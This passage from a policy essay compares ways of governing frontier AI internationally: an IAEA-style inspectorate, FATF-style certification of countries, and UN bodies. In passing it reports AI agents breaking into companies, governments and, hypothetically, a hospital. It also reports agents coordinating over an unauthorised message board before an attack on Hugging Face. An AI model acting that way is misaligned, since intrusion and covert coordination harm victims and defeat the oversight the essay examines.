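Belfield proposes measuring chips instead of the danger itself, because chips are easier to track. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies. By Belfield's estimate, a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, so nobody could hide one for long.

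Belfield concedes that the scheme makes much less sense if better training methods replace computing power, or if developers can spread a training run across many small sites. Methods are already improving fast, so an agency that watched the largest data centres might see a dangerous ability when it first appeared but miss later copies that needed less computing power. The early warning would still be useful if governments spent the intervening years fixing vulnerable software or preparing vaccines.

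Other critics think the nuclear comparison is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies develop AI, digital products are hard for outsiders to detect, and experts disagree about the risks. The technology also changes quickly and unpredictably.

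Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The nuclear precedent also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These points are true, but they support studying nuclear history more than creating an AI version of the IAEA. A proposal for inspectors needs at least a few close similarities between AI and nuclear technology, and the strongest at present is the concentrated supply of chips.

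#### American and Chinese consent

The US government rejects an international agency on principle. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser: "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator." He told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He also said the United States was already testing new models with their developers. In Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026), he said the country leading the field saw no reason to constrain it with new global structures.

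Kratsios had already rejected international control of AI at the UN a year before the Norwegian and Finnish call, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported that he argued in India in February 2026 that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". President Trump told the General Assembly in September that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win overall.

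Part of the American argument is that Americans can vote out a Congress that regulates badly but could not vote out an international agency. But Australians whose records an American AI agent has read cannot vote for Congress. An agency that reported its findings to national governments and left the decisions to them would avoid much of the problem.

China sounds much more willing than the United States to support an international agency. At the Security Council, it called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But China did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call at its launch, and supporting "governance" does not commit it to letting foreign inspectors into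 Chinese laboratories. As long as the United States blocks any such agency, China can support the idea without showing how much inspection it would accept.

Mistrust between the United States and China may matter more than either one's official position. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Inspectors could provide that confirmation, but each government would first have to trust the inspectors, and probably the other government, enough to let them in. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because each had to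 reveal sensitive information to the other.

The United States tried to create a powerful nuclear inspectorate in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's nuclear lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that a plan that locks in one country's lead will never look fair to its rivals. A forum led by the United States would have this problem from the start, as would Belfield's joint project for America and its allies.

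Supporters can reply that consent may grow from limited cooperation. Senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend that experts from both sides compare testing methods without binding commitments and keep disputes over chip exports out of the talks. They think this could grow into a wider network of regulators but do not want it to become global regulation.

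Other countries could also put pressure on developers without waiting for either power. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU make access to their combined markets conditional on mandatory testing and independent audits. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call for greater coordination. Losing all these customers at once would be expensive for a developer. But the United States could retaliate with tariffs, and the first country to drop these requirements would get the newest models before its neighbours.

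As of December 2026, neither of the two countries has consented to real inspections or come close to doing so. They hold about 90% of the world's AI computing power in large clusters, so an agency without them could inspect only the remaining 10%.

#### Inspection without an enforcement arm

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could report a breach but not punish it. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that such an agency would be worth creating, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite IAEA inspections.

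The history of biological weapons suggests that an international AI agency should have inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years, and other governments didn't learn its scale until defectors described it. Inspectors might have missed some of the laboratories, but they would have given other governments a better chance of learning the truth before anyone defected.

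Information can also hold an agreement together without any punishment. Suppose the United States and China have both promised to slow down, and each will keep its promise only while it is at least 80% sure that the other is doing so. Before any inspection, each puts the chance at 60%. Inspectors would catch a cheat 70% of the time and would never accuse an honest country. After a clean report, the chance that the other country is honest is

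0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 83%

so both keep their promises. If the inspectors would catch only 30% of cheats, a clean report would raise the figure to just 68%, and the agreement would collapse. An agency with no power to punish can therefore be valuable, but only if it is good at detection, which brings back the problem of measurement.

The calculation assumes that a country has time to respond after learning that another is cheating. If the cheating country could gain a permanent lead in the month before inspectors noticed, finding out afterwards would do little to help the other country.

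In 2023, Chatham House, despite its doubts about the nuclear model, credited the IAEA with discovering several breaches and helping to reverse all of them except North Korea's. It counted Iran as a success "thus far". Inspectors have since lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, so that judgement now looks too generous. Before losing access, however, they had told other governments how much uranium Iran had.

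#### One agency or several

The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2024 that no single body would govern AI, because the problems were too varied and the politics too complicated. It expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different jobs. Much of this already exists. *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, an essay in Perfil by a former senior OECD official, describes several parts of it. The Global Partnership on AI has 46 members, all of which must endorse principles that many of them did not help write. 194 states, including China, support UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but they have implemented it unevenly. A network of national AI safety institutes began work in 2024.

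Overlapping bodies can each do work they understand, and if one fails, the others can carry on. But overlap also lets everyone assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* notes that many Security Council members worried about intruding on the work of other UN agencies, although none of those agencies is in charge of frontier AI.

The right number of bodies probably depends on the task. Several organisations can usefully study how AI affects schools or wages, because they can check each other's findings. With inspections, however, every extra inspectorate that holds developers' secrets gives spies another target, and a developer that can choose between inspectorates will prefer the mildest. This favours one inspectorate with a narrow job. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* similarly advises the UN against creating a broad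 global agency without a specific mandate.

A narrow body is also quicker to set up. IPS Journal gives two examples that contrast with the slow progress described in the Perfil essay. Governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the 1973 oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. In both cases, they started with an urgent problem and decided what the new body had to do about it.

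#### Capture and abuse

Almost everyone who fears an international AI agency worries that someone else will control it. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warn that China's rules determine what a model may write and reflect the Communist Party's political concerns. If China helped write global standards, a rule against "unsafe" answers might end up banning criticism of governments. Wong and Fedasiuk still want the United States to take part, because its absence would leave China freer to shape the rules.

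Poorer countries worry about the opposite, that a club of rich states would keep the best technology for itself. Critics have long said this of the nuclear system, which lets five countries keep their weapons. Some are also suspicious of the companies. Görgen sees the proposals that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made in the summer of 2026 as parts of a single regime. At the Security Council in September, according to IPS Journal, Yoshua Bengio was the only outside speaker who did not come from industry. No one from civil society spoke, nor did any woman other than countries' representatives.

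Voting rules would not easily settle these fears. If each country had one vote, countries with no frontier developers could outvote the two that have nearly all of them. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would have about three-quarters of them and could decide everything alone. Requiring both kinds of majority to halt a model would give the United States a veto over orders against American developers.

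A simpler protection is to give the agency little power to abuse. An agency that can only inspect and report cannot shut down a company's computers to please a government. It could still leak secrets or write a dishonest report, so member states would need the right to send their own experts to check its work. The drawback is that governments can ignore such an agency, as Iran and North Korea ignored the IAEA. Advocates of an agency that could halt a training run in any country have to explain who would stop it from wrongly halting one, and none of the proposals includes a convincing safeguard.

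### Catastrophes and everyday harms

In 2023, Chowdhury called for a global board in response to the disruption generative AI was already causing, such as lost jobs and false information. OpenAI's founders wanted an agency for catastrophic risks only, and thought individual countries should decide questions such as what an AI is allowed to say.

Many supporters of global oversight want it to cover social and economic harms as well as catastrophic risks. A declaration by The Elders and others, including Robinson and Bengio, says that AI safety must include social, political and economic effects. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists mass unemployment and widespread disinformation beside engineered pandemics. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, considers companies' voluntary rules "nowhere near sufficient" for either existing harms or loss of control, according to Global Issues' *Countries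 must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). IPS Journal objects that the Security Council ignored jobs and inequality, which already affect people's lives.

These harms are serious, but an agency like the IAEA is badly suited to them. Its inspectors look for something that is rare, physically detectable and forbidden by an agreed rule. False information has none of these properties. Governments disagree about what is false, and some spread falsehoods themselves. An international inspector with the power to withdraw a model for misinformation would be most useful to governments that censor heavily.

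Job losses pose a different problem because they can occur even when a model works well. Suppose a new model lets an insurance company replace 2,000 of its 5,000 claims handlers. An inspector would find that the model handles claims well and needs no fixing. The people who lost their jobs would need money, training or new work, which depend on taxes and labour laws that national parliaments control. Countries can cooperate on these matters with other tools, such as the OECD's 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum tax for large companies. That example is discouraging, though, because Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2025.

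A few everyday harms fit an international approach better, and some steps against them would not require inspectors in data centres. Nearly all countries forbid sexual images of children, for instance, so they could agree on a test of whether a model will produce them. An agency could also collect incident reports from many countries and notice that a chatbot was giving the same dangerous medical advice in all of them.

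The IAEA's other job, helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully, may be more relevant here. Belfield's proposed agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI while monitoring safety. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, includes wider access to computing power and skills in its case for an international agency. Such help would give poorer countries a reason to join. But it could also distract the agency or spread the technology it was supposed to control, so the agency would need separate budgets and staff for providing help and monitoring safety.

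### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

The main alternative to an IAEA for AI is to certify countries, as Trager and several co-authors proposed for civilian AI in 2023. Trager's December 2026 essay updates the idea for a time when AI agents have broken into real companies and governments. He sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of development, and wants something governments could build within months.

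His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It began with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration and needed no treaty. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, but does not inspect banks itself, and it puts countries that fail on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks must check transactions with blacklisted countries more carefully. Those that fail to do so risk enormous fines and losing access to dollars, so many stop doing business in those countries. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

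An AI version would work in four steps:

1. Governments announce the new body at a summit and agree on its first standards. These might require outside evaluation of frontier models, reports of incidents, and strict supervision when AI develops its own successors.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own developers.
3. The body reviews each country and publishes a list of those that fall short.
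4. Members refuse to trade AI products, chips or cloud services with countries on the list.

Trager points out that anyone can read a country's laws, so the body could learn whether the United States requires incident reports without sending inspectors to California. It could learn more from cloud companies' data on who uses large amounts of computing power, and from agreements between leading developers to share information.

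Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, reached a similar view in Fortune (2026). AI comes from private companies that compete across borders on commercial infrastructure, much as banks do, whereas nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and tests that others could verify. Banking is the closer match in this respect, although a dangerous AI model, unlike a bank's products, can be copied onto other people's computers.

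#### What certification would miss

Suppose a developer hides that one of its AI agents broke into a hospital. Inspectors with access to the developer's logs might find the break-in themselves. A certifying body would see only that the country had a law requiring reports and a regulator to enforce it. It would learn of the break-in if a journalist or the hospital exposed it, and by then the developer might have released the model.

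The FATF had a similar problem. Countries passed excellent laws but did not use them, so since 2013 its assessors have rated whether the laws work in practice as well as whether they exist. They visit each country and interview officials and banks. An AI body would need to carry out similar assessments, with enough experts to tell a competent regulator from one that approved everything. These assessments would be slower and more intrusive than a review of published laws, and they would reveal little about military AI, which the 2023 scheme left out.

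The larger difficulty is making a powerful country care about being blacklisted. Blacklisting works in finance mostly because banks need dollars and American authorities punish banks that break the rules. The United States helped found the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and provides much of its enforcement power. An AI body would lack that power if the United States stayed out.

Trager thinks that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. In theory those partners have a lot of leverage. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany the optical equipment, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan essential materials. But most of America's AI chips are made in Taiwan, which relies on American weapons to defend itself against China. Taiwan seems very unlikely to cut off American chip companies if Congress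 passed a weak AI law. The FATF itself has been cautious with large countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine asked it to.

Certification would probably work best on countries with some AI industry and much to lose from trade restrictions. It could stop a developer from moving to a country with no rules, and it could give countries like Norway and Singapore a common standard to require of foreign companies. It requires much less of governments than an inspectorate does, which is an advantage when two of them will not admit inspectors. Certification could also come before inspections, which would be a smaller step for a country that already had to supervise its developers and share information about computing power.

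### China's organisation and the UN panel

Two new international bodies for AI exist, but neither oversees developers. China announced the first, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 38 countries in 2026. According to an essay in Perfil, it aims to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by helping developing countries build and use AI. The essay's Bengali version in Prothom Alo, *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, reports that the organisation will invest in infrastructure and transfer technology, and that all its founding members are partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of construction and investment abroad.

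None of these tasks involves inspecting a laboratory or ruling on a model, but a government that cannot afford a data centre may find them more attractive than anything in the Norwegian and Finnish call. The call's signatories offer poorer countries expertise and "trusted evaluation" but no money. A country that depends on Chinese equipment might also be reluctant to support inspections that China opposed. The essay cites a Reuters report that the US State Department was preparing to press its partners to choose a side.

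The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it poses, much as a UN scientific panel has long done for climate change. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa told UN News (2026) that the panel's report gives every government independent science drawn from every region. This matters most to countries that cannot afford their own testing institute and would otherwise rely on what the companies tell them.

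The panel can also respond to events. In September it published a brief on loss of human control, which described how OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate before the attack on Hugging Face. But it cannot demand a developer's records, test an unreleased model or tell anyone what to do. Guterres encouraged frontier developers to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but they are free to decline. Bengio told UN News that the world lacks the right national and international tools to govern AI.

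Guterres is stepping down as UN Secretary-General after ten years, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for AI governance. A successor less interested in AI could let the proposal for an agency fade, though even a supportive one could not create the agency without the member states. Governments will have another chance to discuss the proposal at the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to bring a common safety agenda and clear limits on what frontier developers may build.
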